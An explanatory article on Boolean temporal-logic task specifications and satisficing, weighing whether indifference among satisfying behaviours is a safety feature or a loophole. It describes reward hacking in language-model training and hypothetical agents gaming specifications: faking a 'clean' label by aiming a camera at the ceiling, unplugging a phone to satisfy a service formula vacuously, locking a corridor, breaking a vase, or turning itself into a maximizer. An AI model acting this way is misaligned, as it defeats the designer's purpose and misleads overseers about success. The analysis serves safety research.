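# Boolean Task Specifications and the Choice Among Satisfying Behaviours: Safety Feature or Loophole?

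## What it means for a task specification to be indifferent

A Boolean task specification describes a task that every possible behaviour of an agent either satisfies or fails. "Deliver the parcel" is one, provided that nothing counts except whether the parcel arrives. The usual alternative in artificial intelligence is a numerical reward or cost, which ranks behaviours from worse to better. Engineers who plan for robots or train software agents often write Boolean specifications in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Amir Pnueli brought it into the study of programs in 1977. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark of navigation and robot-arm tasks, prefer formulas in this logic to instructions in ordinary language, which are often ambiguous, because a formula has one exact meaning. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022),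 in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, object that real tasks mix things that must happen with things that would merely be nice, and that a single score erases the difference.

A Boolean task specification ranks all successful behaviours equally, even if they look very different to an observer. People disagree about whether this indifference makes an agent safer or leaves it a loophole, and much of the disagreement arises because they use "indifferent" to mean different things.

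### States, policies and traces

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions available to the agent in each state, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In the simplest case it maps the present state to an action; in general it maps the whole history to a probability distribution over actions. Running a policy produces a behaviour, which is a sequence of states.

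A formula refers to states only through their labels. The modeller chooses a vocabulary of atomic propositions, plain yes-or-no statements such as "delivered" or "at the door", and a labelling function assigns to each state the propositions that are true there. Replacing every state in a behaviour with its labels gives a trace. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026), a study of what a satisfied formula reveals about a trained policy, describes the labels as the only channel through which a specification can refer to events in the process. If no proposition mentions the vase in the hallway, a run that breaks the vase and a run that spares it can have the same trace, and no formula over that vocabulary can then distinguish them.

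### The temporal operators

Formulas combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not", and with four operators that concern time:

- X p ("next"): p is true at the next step.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that one.

F and G can both be defined using "until": F p is shorthand for "true U p", and G p is shorthand for "not F not p". The operators also nest. Voloshin and colleagues describe a robot that must walk for ever between an office and a coffee room. They write this task as GF(office and XF coffee), meaning that again and again, the robot is in the office and afterwards reaches the coffee room. A cost that depends only on the robot's present location and action cannot express that task, because the right move in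 the corridor depends on where the robot has just been.

Some authors evaluate formulas on infinite traces and others on finite ones. Bacchiani uses finite traces because training episodes stop at a fixed step. In that version, X p is false at the last step. In both versions, a trace either satisfies a formula or does not. The behaviours that satisfy the formula form its satisfying set, and each of them is a witness. Some witnesses satisfy a formula vacuously, because a condition in it never arises.

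Many practical tasks have a natural end, and the theory has a precise term for them. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a good prefix as a finite sequence x such that x followed by any infinite continuation y satisfies the property. A property is co-safe if every sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix. "F delivered" is co-safe: the first step at which "delivered" is true settles the matter. "G not broken" is not, since no finite stretch of intact crockery rules out a breakage tomorrow. (It belongs to the mirror-image class of safety properties, where a finite stretch can settle failure but never success.)

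Designers who want to include a prohibition in a co-safe task must therefore limit how long it applies. *Guiding Multi-agent Multi-task Reinforcement Learning by a Hierarchical Framework* (2024) does this in the standard way, replacing a permanent ban with a formula of the form "not broken U delivered", which forbids breakage before the delivery. Once the parcel arrives, neither the ban nor anything else in the formula applies, because nothing that follows a good prefix can change the verdict.

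Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, show how this works in a planning algorithm. They translate a co-safe formula into a small automaton that reads the labels one at a time and tracks progress. Its accepting states are absorbing, so the automaton never leaves one after entering it. Pairing each state of the world with a state of the automaton turns the task, whatever its original wording, into reaching a target set.

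### From a verdict to something an agent can pursue

Chance enters because the same policy can succeed on one day and fail on the next. The satisfaction probability of a policy π for a formula φ is the probability that a trace generated by π satisfies φ. Equivalently, it is an average of ones and zeros:

Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[1 if the trace satisfies φ, and 0 otherwise].

Each trace either satisfies the specification or doesn't, but a policy satisfies it with a probability between 0 and 1, so some policies can be better than others. Guo and colleagues follow the usual convention and call a policy optimal if it maximizes this probability. An agent that chooses an optimal policy in this sense is a probability maximizer. A threshold satisficer accepts any policy whose satisfaction probability reaches a set level.

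Xuan and Wang combine both rules in a single problem, which is to maximize the probability of satisfying one formula while satisfying another with at least some threshold probability. In their small worked example, the threshold is 0.9. One policy satisfies the second formula with certainty and the first with probability 0.5. The optimal policy satisfies the second with probability exactly 0.9 and the first with probability 0.6. Exceeding the threshold does not improve the objective, so the optimal policy gives up the excess to make satisfying the first formula more likely.

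An agent that learns by trial and error needs a reward signal. The most direct way to turn a specification into one is to give a fixed positive reward at the end of the episode if the trace satisfies the formula, and nothing otherwise. Bacchiani calls this sparse acceptance. The expected reward is then the fixed reward multiplied by the satisfaction probability, so the same policies maximise both.

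Common variants are not quite equivalent. *LTL2Action* (2021) gives the agent +1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false, and ends the episode in either case. *DeepLTL* (2024) gives +1 for completing a sequence of subgoals, −1 for a violation and zero otherwise. With these rewards, a policy that satisfies the formula in 60 per cent of episodes and violates it in the rest has an expected reward of 0.2. A policy that satisfies it in 50 per cent and otherwise reaches the time limit without a violation scores 0.5, despite its lower satisfaction probability. The penalty adds a preference for caution that is not in the formula.

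Discounting, which shrinks rewards that arrive later, adds a preference for speed. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, certain success at step 100 is worth about 0.37, while a 50% chance of success at step 10 is worth more, about 0.45. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, warn that at practical discount factors the discounted return may differ substantially from the satisfaction probability. Without discounting, however, the usual learning algorithms lose their guarantee of converging on the right answer. Xuan and Wang's method uses discounting only to find the states from which the current policy can never reach the target, and evaluates the rest without it.

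The idea of settling for a good enough option is much older than Boolean task specifications. The economist Herbert Simon proposed it for human beings, who in his view have neither the information nor the computing power to find the best option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he replaced the finely graded payoff of economic theory with one that has only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. In his example, a house seller has an acceptable price of $15,000, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both score 1. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described a procedure he called satisficing, in which a person forms an aspiration about how good an option to look for, searches, and takes the first option that meets it. The aspiration level tends to rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce.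 Simon's two-valued payoff is in effect a Boolean specification, and he recognised that it leaves open which satisfactory option is chosen. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking for another, and Simon conceded that it is hard to predict which mate that will be because there is no theory of the order in which players examine their moves.

### Three kinds of indifference

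A formula's indifference concerns traces. By definition, all traces that satisfy a Boolean specification count the same.

An objective is indifferent if it gives the same score to any two policies with equal satisfaction probability. Sparse acceptance has this property. It still ranks a policy at 0.99 above one at 0.97, so the score depends on how likely success is but not on what success looks like. A discount factor removes the property, since two equally reliable policies then score differently if one is slower. Designers can also remove it on purpose. Voloshin and colleagues first find all the policies with the highest possible satisfaction probability, then pick the one that uses the least time, energy or effort. This secondary criterion means their objective is no longer indifferent, although the formula itself still doesn't distinguish between those policies.

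An agent would be indifferent if nothing in the trained system favoured one satisfying behaviour over another. Whether that holds is an empirical question about what a particular training process produced, which no definition can settle, and there is some evidence against it even in very simple learners. Bacchiani trained agents on FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent must reach a goal and stay out of the holes. An added rule required any agent that stepped on an activation square to visit a reset square later. Routes that touch the activation square and routes that avoid it can be equally short and successful. Under a sparse acceptance reward, the learned policy in 44 of 50 training runs left the reset rule idle more than comparable policies did on average. A second reward, which also paid for progress towards satisfaction and which Bacchiani proves to have the same set of optimal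 policies, shifted the average in the opposite direction. Neither objective favours triggering the reset rule or leaving it idle, yet the learners showed tendencies that depended on how the reward was given. This result comes from one configuration of one toy problem, though Bacchiani repeated it with a different learning algorithm and other settings.

The three do not always hold together in practice, so an argument that establishes one does not establish the next. For example, a proof that extra parcels add nothing to an objective gives little evidence about whether a trained robot will fetch them.

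### Five ways to deliver a parcel

This example and its numbers are invented. A robot in an office building has the task "F delivered", where "delivered" becomes true when a particular parcel reaches its addressee. The robot can choose from five plans.

| Plan | What happens | Satisfaction probability | Reward per parcel | Probability maximizer | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
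| Careful | Delivers the parcel and parks | 0.97 | | | accepts | |
| Hasty | Breaks a vase on the way to delivering the parcel | 0.97 | | | accepts | |
| Wanderer | Delivers the parcel, then roams the building and blocks a fire door | 0.97 | | | accepts | |
| Hoarder | Delivers the parcel, then brings 39 more taken from other rooms | 0.97 | selects | | accepts | |
| Guarded | Locks the corridor so that nobody can interfere, then delivers the parcel | 0.99 | | selects | accepts | accepts |

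A reward for each parcel makes Hoarder the best plan by a wide margin. If the other 39 parcels always follow a successful first delivery, Hoarder delivers 0.97 × 40, or 38.8, parcels on average, and every other plan averages less than one. Under the Boolean task, the extra parcels neither raise nor lower Hoarder's score, so it ties with Careful.

The probability maximizer selects Guarded because locking people out of the corridor raises the probability of satisfying the formula from 0.97 to 0.99. The formula is indifferent between a delivery through a locked corridor and one through an open corridor, but the objective ranks the behaviour with the higher probability first. Without Guarded, the maximizer would face a four-way tie.

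With a threshold of 0.95, all five plans pass, so the rule doesn't choose among them. What the robot does depends on something else, such as which plan its search finds first. A designer who finds this too lax might raise the threshold to 0.98, hoping for a more dependable robot, but that eliminates Careful and leaves only the plan that locks the corridor.

A designer can fix some of this by adding clauses to the formula. Given a label for the vase, "F delivered and G not broken" excludes Hasty, and similar clauses could deal with the fire door and the corridor if the designer thinks of them in time. As the task stands, though, none of the four rules singles out Careful, which is presumably the plan that whoever wrote "F delivered" had in mind.

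Those who regard indifference as a safety feature point to Hoarder. A Boolean goal gives no credit for the other 39 parcels, so an agent that has succeeded gains nothing by going further. Others regard indifference as a loophole because Hasty and Wanderer count as complete successes, and nothing in the goal favours Careful over them.

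## The case that indifference is a safety feature

People who want Boolean goals for capable agents worry about plans like Hoarder. An agent that can always score a little higher always has an incentive to get more time, material and control over its surroundings, and its designer has to anticipate everything it might do to get them. A Boolean goal removes much of that incentive because the agent gains nothing by exceeding it.

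### A ceiling on what success is worth

Under any Boolean objective, no outcome scores higher than success, whatever rule the agent uses to choose a policy. Extra resources therefore add nothing to the score, and finishing sooner adds nothing unless the designer discounts later rewards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, wants a goal to have more than a maximum score. *Task (AI goal)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, defines a task, in his technical sense, as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by optimizing a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because it covers paperclips anywhere in space and future time, and more effort always yields more of them. "Deliver this parcel by noon" seems to be a task, because it concerns a single parcel,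 ends at noon, and earns the maximum score once the parcel is delivered.

Effort is harder to bound than outcomes. An agent that maximizes its probability of success can keep working to make success slightly more certain, like the broomstick in Yudkowsky's example that keeps pouring water into a full cauldron. A threshold satisficer has no such reason to continue, because it accepts any policy with, say, at least a 95 per cent chance of success. Arbital identifies no series of increasingly laborious policies in which such an agent would rate each one above the last. Any Boolean objective therefore puts a ceiling on outcomes, but only the threshold satisficer has a task in the full sense, with effort bounded too. Even then, the entry adds, every process inside the agent needs the same property. A subroutine that improved memory efficiency as far as possible would be open-ended, however modest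 the main goal.

Yudkowsky pairs tasks with mild optimization, which limits how hard the agent searches. A mild optimizer told to paint one car pink paints one car and stops, without searching through strange plans for one that would make success slightly more certain. A threshold permits this restraint but does not enforce it, because a plan with a 99.999999 per cent chance of success also clears a 95 per cent threshold. Yudkowsky wants mildness because an agent that searches for the best possible score is more likely to find a designer's mistake, such as a slightly wrong penalty for side effects, than an agent that settles for a decent score.

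### Errors at the top of the scale

The same reasoning applies to any numerical proxy for what people want. Any such proxy is wrong about some plans, and the ones it overrates tend to rank near the top because the error raises their scores.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent can choose among many plans, and a proxy scores each one out of 100. Ten plans are exploits, which score 100 but are really worth −1,000. Every other plan scores less than 100 and is worth exactly its score. The table compares an agent that picks a plan with the top score with agents that choose uniformly at random among all plans above a threshold.

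| Rule | Ordinary plans that pass | Their average worth | Chance of an exploit | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 0 | – | 100% | −1,000 |
| Any plan scoring 80 or more | 50 | 85 | 10/60, about 17% | −96 |
| Any plan scoring 60 or more | 200 | 70 | 10/210, about 5% | 19 |
| Any plan scoring 40 or more | 1,000 | 55 | 10/1,010, about 1% | 45 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 excludes 150 ordinary plans and no exploits. The remaining ordinary plans are better on average, but the overall average result is worse because exploits make up a larger share of the plans. Lowering the threshold helps here, though a low enough threshold would admit plans that are hardly worth carrying out.

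The calculation assumes that exploits are rare among the plans that pass and that the agent chooses uniformly among those plans. With 400 exploits instead of ten, an agent using the threshold of 60 would choose an exploit two times in three. A Boolean goal does not by itself make the choice uniform. If the agent examines plans in some order and takes the first that passes, and the exploits happen to be short or easy to find, the percentages in the table no longer apply.

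A threshold on the score turns the proxy into a Boolean goal, which each plan passes or fails. If every plan were certain to pass, a probability maximizer that broke ties at random would have the same odds of choosing an exploit as the agents in the table. But if exploits pass slightly more reliably than ordinary plans, it goes back to choosing an exploit every time. A threshold satisficer keeps the lower odds as long as the ordinary plans are reliable enough to qualify.

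*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains a similar theorem. It assumes that at most q of an environment's N states report a false reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one uniformly at random from those whose reported reward is at least δ, and stays there. With δ = 1 − √(q/N), its average loss per step, compared with the best policy, is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/N))². If one of 100 states is corrupt, δ is 0.9, and the theorem assumes that at least ten states report a reward that high. At most one of those is corrupt, so the agent has at least a 0.9 chance of a true reward of at least 0.9, and its average loss is at most 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. An agent that goes to the highest reported reward may end up in the corrupt state and get nothing. The guarantee is much weaker when 25 of the 100 states are corrupt, because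 the bound on the loss rises to 0.75.

Work on language models gives the argument some empirical support. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and train the language model to score well on it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting answers too aggressively by an imperfect score must reduce their true quality. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), reports that true quality typically rises to a single peak and then declines as optimisation increases.

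Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested whether a ceiling on the reward helps. They trained a small language model, Gemma2-2B, on the raw score of a reward model. The score kept rising while the answers got worse. After one pass through the data, the model won 0.1 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons against its starting point, as judged by another language model. When they passed the score through a curve that flattens out at 1, the model won 71 per cent. A lower fixed ceiling on the raw score also reduced the damage. When they clipped the score to within one standard deviation of its running average, the model won no comparisons, perhaps because that ceiling rises with the scores.

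These results support capping the reward more than strict indifference. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly and then levels off gradually, and one reward curve with a more abrupt transition still led to reward hacking late in training. A Boolean goal has the most abrupt transition possible. Fu and colleagues also attribute part of the benefit to steadier training, since bounded rewards are easier for the learner to predict, and the gain was smaller with a training algorithm that doesn't make such predictions.

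*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical case for a reward with only two values. In its setup, a developer assigns each possible answer a reward between 0 and B. The language model then maximises reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from its original distribution over answers. Each answer's original probability is therefore multiplied by e^(reward/β), and the results are rescaled. Wang and colleagues prove that the developer does best for the user by giving the full B to every answer worth more to the user than a threshold, and 0 to every answer worth less. The best threshold equals the average value the user ends up receiving. All the rewarded answers get the same multiplier, so the choice among them follows their relative odds in the original model.

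The theorem assumes the user's values are known and relies on the limit B to bound errors. In practice, Wang and colleagues found the hard threshold too sensitive to small changes, so they smoothed it. They also tried plain capping, which reduces every score above a limit to that limit and leaves the rest unchanged. With one of their two methods for generating answers, capping lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, about the same as the unmodified model's, because it erased the difference between the best answers and merely acceptable ones.

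### Tasks that are indifferent by design

That loss matters only if the designer cares about the difference, and often designers don't. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) gives the example of a machine that has to operate within its battery life. Requiring the machine to minimise consumption would be stricter than the task demands, and may rule out solutions that serve other purposes better.

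*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes this idea precise. A designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. Her task can take the form of a set of acceptable policies, which can be any non-empty set of deterministic policies, and she does not mind which of them Bob follows. In the strict version, a reward conveys the task if all the acceptable policies have the same expected return from the start and every other policy has a lower one. In the looser "range" version, the acceptable policies may have different expected returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

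The strict version, like a Boolean objective, is indifferent among acceptable policies. The range version suits a threshold satisficer, since a threshold between the worst acceptable policy and the best unacceptable one admits all the acceptable policies and no others. A maximizer given the same reward would always choose the highest-scoring policies, even though Alice is indifferent among the acceptable ones.

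A Markov reward, the usual kind, depends only on the present state and action (and sometimes the next state). Abel and colleagues prove that no such reward can express certain sets of acceptable policies. One of their examples has two states with the same two actions available in each, and the acceptable policies are those that use each action exactly once. This is like a robot that passes two doors and should lock exactly one of them, when its state at the second door does not record what it did at the first. If locking only the first door is optimal, then "lock" is a best action at the first door and "leave open" is a best action at the second. If locking only the second door is also optimal, the reverse is true as well. Both actions are then best at both doors, so locking both doors and locking neither are also optimal.

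*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives an exact condition for this. A set of policies is the optimal set of some Markov reward if and only if it can be defined by listing the permitted actions in each state and allowing every combination of them. "Always go in the same direction" fails the condition because a policy that takes different permitted directions in different states would also have to be optimal.

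A temporal logic formula can describe the door task directly, provided that its labels register the moment of locking: (F lockA and G not lockB) or (F lockB and G not lockA). Planners build an automaton from such a formula, and this automaton supplies the memory that the robot's state lacks. A reward that can also depend on the automaton's state can then convey the task, so the obstacle is missing memory rather than the use of a numerical reward. A reward with several components can also overcome this obstacle. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that such a reward can characterize every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

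In one of the weaker counterexamples, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither ever reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) argues that the two policies produce the same distribution of outcomes, so its formalism treats them as interchangeable. The door example does not have this weakness, because all four policies lead to visibly different behaviour.

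Inexpressible sets also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every configuration some sets had no matching reward. The range version was expressible more often than the strict one, and sets of very dissimilar policies were expressible least often. When a matching reward exists, their algorithm finds it in polynomial time. They tried the algorithm on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways, where the two acceptable policies kept well clear of the fire. A learner trained on the constructed reward quickly found one of the two. Under the ordinary reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the learned policy still differed slightly from both.

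Indifference can therefore be part of what a designer means, and a reward that ranks the acceptable policies may misstate the task. But this argument depends on the policies in the set actually being acceptable. Alice picks hers one by one, whereas someone who writes a formula accepts whatever satisfies it, including behaviour they never considered.

### Thresholds can be easier to compute

For one family of problems, settling for "good enough" is easier to compute than finding the optimum. This matters because few engineers would settle if it were much harder. Bansal and colleagues study games in which two players take turns moving a token along the edges of a graph. Each move has a cost, whose weight shrinks by a factor d at every step. One player wants a low total and the other a high one. Optimization means finding the total that both players can hold each other to. Satisficing means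 checking only whether a player can keep the total on the right side of a given threshold.

Value iteration, the standard optimization method, solves the game for one move, then for two, and so on. Bansal and colleagues prove that when d is a whole number, the number of rounds it needs is proportional to the number of positions, V. For a game with E edges, the total work grows roughly as V² × E, including the arithmetic on increasingly long fractions. Stopping once the threshold question is answered doesn't reduce the worst-case work, because deciding a threshold close to the optimum takes as long as finding the optimum.

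The faster method uses an automaton that reads the costs one at a time and tracks how far the running total is from the threshold. The automaton rejects permanently once the total is too far above the threshold for later costs to bring it back down, and accepts permanently once the total is too far below for later costs to push it over. When d is a whole number, there are only finitely many states in between. Running the automaton alongside the game reduces the problem to the simpler one of reaching or avoiding certain positions, which can be solved in time proportional to V + E. The time also grows with the largest single cost and the length of the threshold when written out.

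In an experiment on 291 games ranging from 3 to more than 50,000 positions, the optimizer solved only games with fewer than 200 positions. The automaton-based tool solved much larger ones.

The threshold has in effect become a Boolean specification, so it combines easily with a temporal logic formula, whereas optimization does not. *Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues, 2022) describes a game with a good state and a bad state, in which the player can move freely between them but the formula requires visiting the bad one infinitely often. Suppose the good state earns 1 and the bad one −1, with d = 2 and a start in the good state. Never leaving the good state would total 2 but violate the formula. Visiting the bad state every tenth step totals about 1.998, and every twentieth step slightly more. Each postponement improves the total, so no best strategy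 exists, but visiting every tenth step is enough to satisfy both the formula and a threshold of 1.99.

The advantage has limits. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) gives an automaton size of up to doubly exponential in the length of a safety or co-safe formula, so a long formula can cancel the saving. Whole-number values of d also discount the future steeply. Even d = 2 halves the weight of the future at each step, while the discount factor of 0.99 common in reinforcement learning corresponds to a d of about 1.01. The 2022 paper uses approximation to extend the method to some values of d between 1 and 2. Any strategy it finds is correct, but it can miss strategies that exist. Most importantly, these results concern thresholds on cost in games where the only uncertainty is the opponent's next move. They do not establish that meeting a threshold on satisfaction probability is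 easier than finding the maximum.

### Room for a second criterion

Ties also let a designer use a small penalty to choose among plans. Suppose the designer of the parcel robot adds a penalty for disturbing the building, which every plan except Careful incurs once. With a reward of 1 per parcel, Hoarder leads Careful by 38.8 to 0.97, so the penalty has to exceed 37.83 to change the robot's choice. A designer who had not foreseen Hoarder would have no reason to set it so high. With a threshold of 0.95, all five plans pass, and if the penalty decides only among plans that pass, any positive penalty selects Careful.

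Any Boolean objective can leave ties of this kind, and the method of Voloshin and colleagues uses them by picking the lowest-cost policy among the most reliable ones. But a threshold leaves far more policies to choose from. The researchers of SatisfIA, a project on agents that aim for set targets, point out that maximization typically singles out one policy or a few equivalent ones, whereas a target leaves a large set from which to select for safety. In the parcel example, the probability maximizer can choose only Guarded, so a tie-breaking penalty has no effect.

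## The case that indifference is a loophole

A Boolean goal treats all satisfying behaviours as equal, which leaves room for a designer to add a penalty that chooses among them. If the designer adds none, the agent must break the ties in some other way, and the goal gives it no guidance. Critics hold that far more behaviours satisfy such a goal than most people imagine, including many that nobody would call a success.

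### A button and a spare minute

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, made the objection in 2015 with a trivial task. His agent is a satisficer that needs an expected score of at least 0.5, and it can reach that by pressing a button within the next minute to make one paperclip. Pressing the button and then stopping, which most people would predict, satisfies the goal no better than any other plan that includes pressing the button. The agent could first write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, or send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese. It could also turn itself into a maximizer of paperclips or of something else.

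In a follow-up, *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong contrasts this with the satisficer people intuitively imagine, which makes the least effort needed, disturbs the world no more than it has to, and accepts failure if success would require a mess. None of this follows from having a threshold, so a designer who wants it has to define it and build it in. Armstrong's attempt at a definition is demanding. For example, the satisficer's existence should make little difference to agents with other goals, and the satisficer should neither effectively help an agent that maximizes the satisficer's goal nor effectively resist one that minimizes it.

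A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how little the goal excludes. Suppose the minute consists of 60 steps, and at each step the agent can press the button, wait, or do one of eight other things. There are then 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of actions. The agent never presses the button in 0.9⁶⁰ of them, or about 0.2 per cent. The other 99.8 per cent satisfy the goal, but only 60 of those sequences consist of one press and 59 waits.

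But most of the remaining sequences would be aimless fidgeting. Turning the universe into cream cheese takes a long, well-organised plan, and random actions are very unlikely to add up to one. Armstrong's argument therefore shows that a threshold does not guarantee restraint, but it does not show that the agent will probably do something terrible. How likely that is depends on where the agent's candidate plans come from.

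One commenter on the follow-up objected that a fully specified satisficer is perfectly predictable, because it considers options in a set order and takes the first whose score meets the threshold. If the order runs from mild to drastic, an agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness will adjust the curtains before it considers using a satellite to block the sun. This is correct, and it fills the gap Simon noticed in the chess player's case. But it also supports Armstrong's main point, because the restraint comes entirely from the ordering. If the order were reversed, the agent would choose the satellite with the same threshold.

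### Vacuous success, unmentioned damage and false labels

In most of Armstrong's examples, the behaviour achieves the task's purpose but does something extra. A formula can also have degenerate witnesses, which are behaviours that satisfy it but defeat its purpose. The remedy depends on what has gone wrong.

G(request → F answer), where the arrow means "if … then", is the usual formula for a service that must answer every request. As Bacchiani points out, it holds on any trace without requests, whether or not the service would have answered one. A help-desk robot can therefore satisfy it by unplugging the telephone. This satisfaction is vacuous, and it is also degenerate because the help desk exists to give people answers.

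The robot that breaks a vase while carrying out "F delivered" achieves its purpose but damages something the formula doesn't mention. Another commenter on Armstrong's follow-up gave an extreme version. If "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" is hardly more difficult than "make ten paperclips", an agent that is satisfied with ten may choose whichever plan its search finds first. Doing damage often takes less effort than avoiding it, as when the shortest route to the door crosses a flower bed, so a lazy agent isn't necessarily harmless.

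In other cases the agent makes a label true even though the fact it stands for is false. Suppose a cleaning robot has the task "F clean", and its software sets "clean" to true whenever the camera sees no rubbish. The robot can satisfy this task by pointing the camera at the ceiling. This cannot happen in the mathematical model, where labels are correct by definition, but a real robot computes its labels with sensors and software, and its own actions can make them wrong.

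A designer can discover from the formula alone that a robot could satisfy G(request → F answer) by unplugging the telephone. Replacing "answer" with "false" turns the formula into G(not request), which holds on exactly the traces with no requests, where answering played no part. A program can do this for each proposition in turn and list the ways the formula could hold vacuously. Checking whether a particular robot does any of these things also requires its traces. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* notes that it is not even clear how to define vacuity for formulas without a system meant to satisfy them.

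No replacement of this kind in "F delivered" reveals the risk to the vase. A program could at least list the propositions the formula doesn't use, but broken vases would be on that list only if the vocabulary had a proposition for them. Inspecting "F clean" doesn't reveal the camera trick either. Someone has to compare the label with the floor, because "clean" becomes true whether the robot sweeps the floor or turns its camera away.

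### How engineers came to distrust a passed test

Vacuity first became a practical concern in model checking, where a program checks whether a system satisfies a formula on all its possible runs. The tool typically produces a run that breaks the formula when a system fails, but Kupferman and Vardi report in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that most tools offered no witness to explain a pass. They describe a growing awareness that engineers should suspect an error even when the system passes. For example, a chip might pass G(request → F answer) only because a wiring mistake blocks every request.

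Beer and colleagues devised an efficient method for detecting vacuous passes in a restricted class of formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to more expressive ones. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes the test as checking whether a property still holds after the tool makes it stricter. In the telephone formula, replacing "answer" with "false" gives G(not request), as before. Replacing "request" with "true" gives GF answer, which requires answers to keep coming whether or not there are any requests. A system that satisfies either stricter formula satisfies the original vacuously.

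The same method can produce an interesting witness, which is a run of the system that satisfies the original formula but not the stricter one. When the stricter formula is G(not request), the witness is a run in which someone makes a request and gets an answer. It shows the engineer that the part of the formula about answers applied in at least one run.

Purandare and Somenzi say that vacuous passes often signal a problem in the system's model, its environment or the formula. But a vacuous pass is not always a defect. A device that sends out the time every second satisfies GF answer, and its users may be happy with it. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite reports that people who check real systems do not regard every vacuity as a problem. They add that some definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms, so an engineer may wait a long time for results of no interest.

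The problem is more serious when a program chooses the behaviour. In model checking, someone has usually designed the system to do a job, and vacuity is an accident that the tool can detect. A program that searches for any behaviour satisfying a formula may return a vacuous one because it is the easiest to find.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, examine this problem in synthesis, where a program builds a system from a formula. Such formulas commonly have the form "if the environment keeps its assumptions, the system keeps its guarantees". They compare this form to a coach's promise to the team's owners that the team will win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

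One of their formulas has the same flaw. It assumes that the environment keeps making requests forever but never repeats a request until it gets an answer. If both assumptions hold, the system must answer every request at the next step. The system can satisfy this formula by never answering. After the first request, the environment must either ask again, which breaks the rule against repetition, or stay silent, which breaks the rule that requests keep coming. Either way, an assumption fails, so the formula holds.

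Bloem and colleagues call correctness in this sense a very incomplete notion of what is desirable in a system. Their point also applies to learning agents, which likewise find their behaviour through search. Most of Bacchiani's FrozenLake agents, for example, left the reset rule idle unusually often under sparse acceptance.

### A parallel objection in ethics

Philosophers have argued along similar lines about satisficing consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough. Michael Slote proposed it in 1984 as a less demanding alternative to the view that people must always do what has the best consequences. The usual objection is that it permits choosing a worse option for no reason. Tenenbaum argues in *Acting and satisficing* that it can be reasonable to accept $150,000 for a house rather than hold out for more, because waiting brings anxiety. But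 if a buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, taking the lower one because it is good enough would be irrational. In Tim Mulgan's example, a trolley is carrying ten people towards a cliff. A bystander can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag in its way, or by shooting a man called Bob so that his body falls on the track. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, which achieves about 90 per cent of the good available, so a threshold of 90 per cent permits the murder. Ben Bradley called this the gratuitous prevention of goodness, and found it in almost every version of the view he examined.

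Richard Yetter Chappell tried to repair the view by setting the threshold on effort. Morality can demand only a limited amount of effort, but anyone who exerts more must do as much good as that effort allows. Shooting Bob is then wrong if pushing the sandbag is no harder. Slater (2023), in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, replies that a slight difference in effort brings the problem back. Suppose you can save one child from a collapsing building by letting your arms be crushed, or save two in the same way and also catch a cold. You have no duty to make so great a sacrifice, but if you do, Chappell's rule lets you save only one child, because saving two takes slightly more effort. Slater also considers comparing the extra good with the extra effort. This would condemn saving only one child, but it could excuse a murderer who hates Bob so much that pushing the sandbag instead would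 take enormous willpower. Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, nevertheless defends a ratio in place of Chappell's fixed limit.

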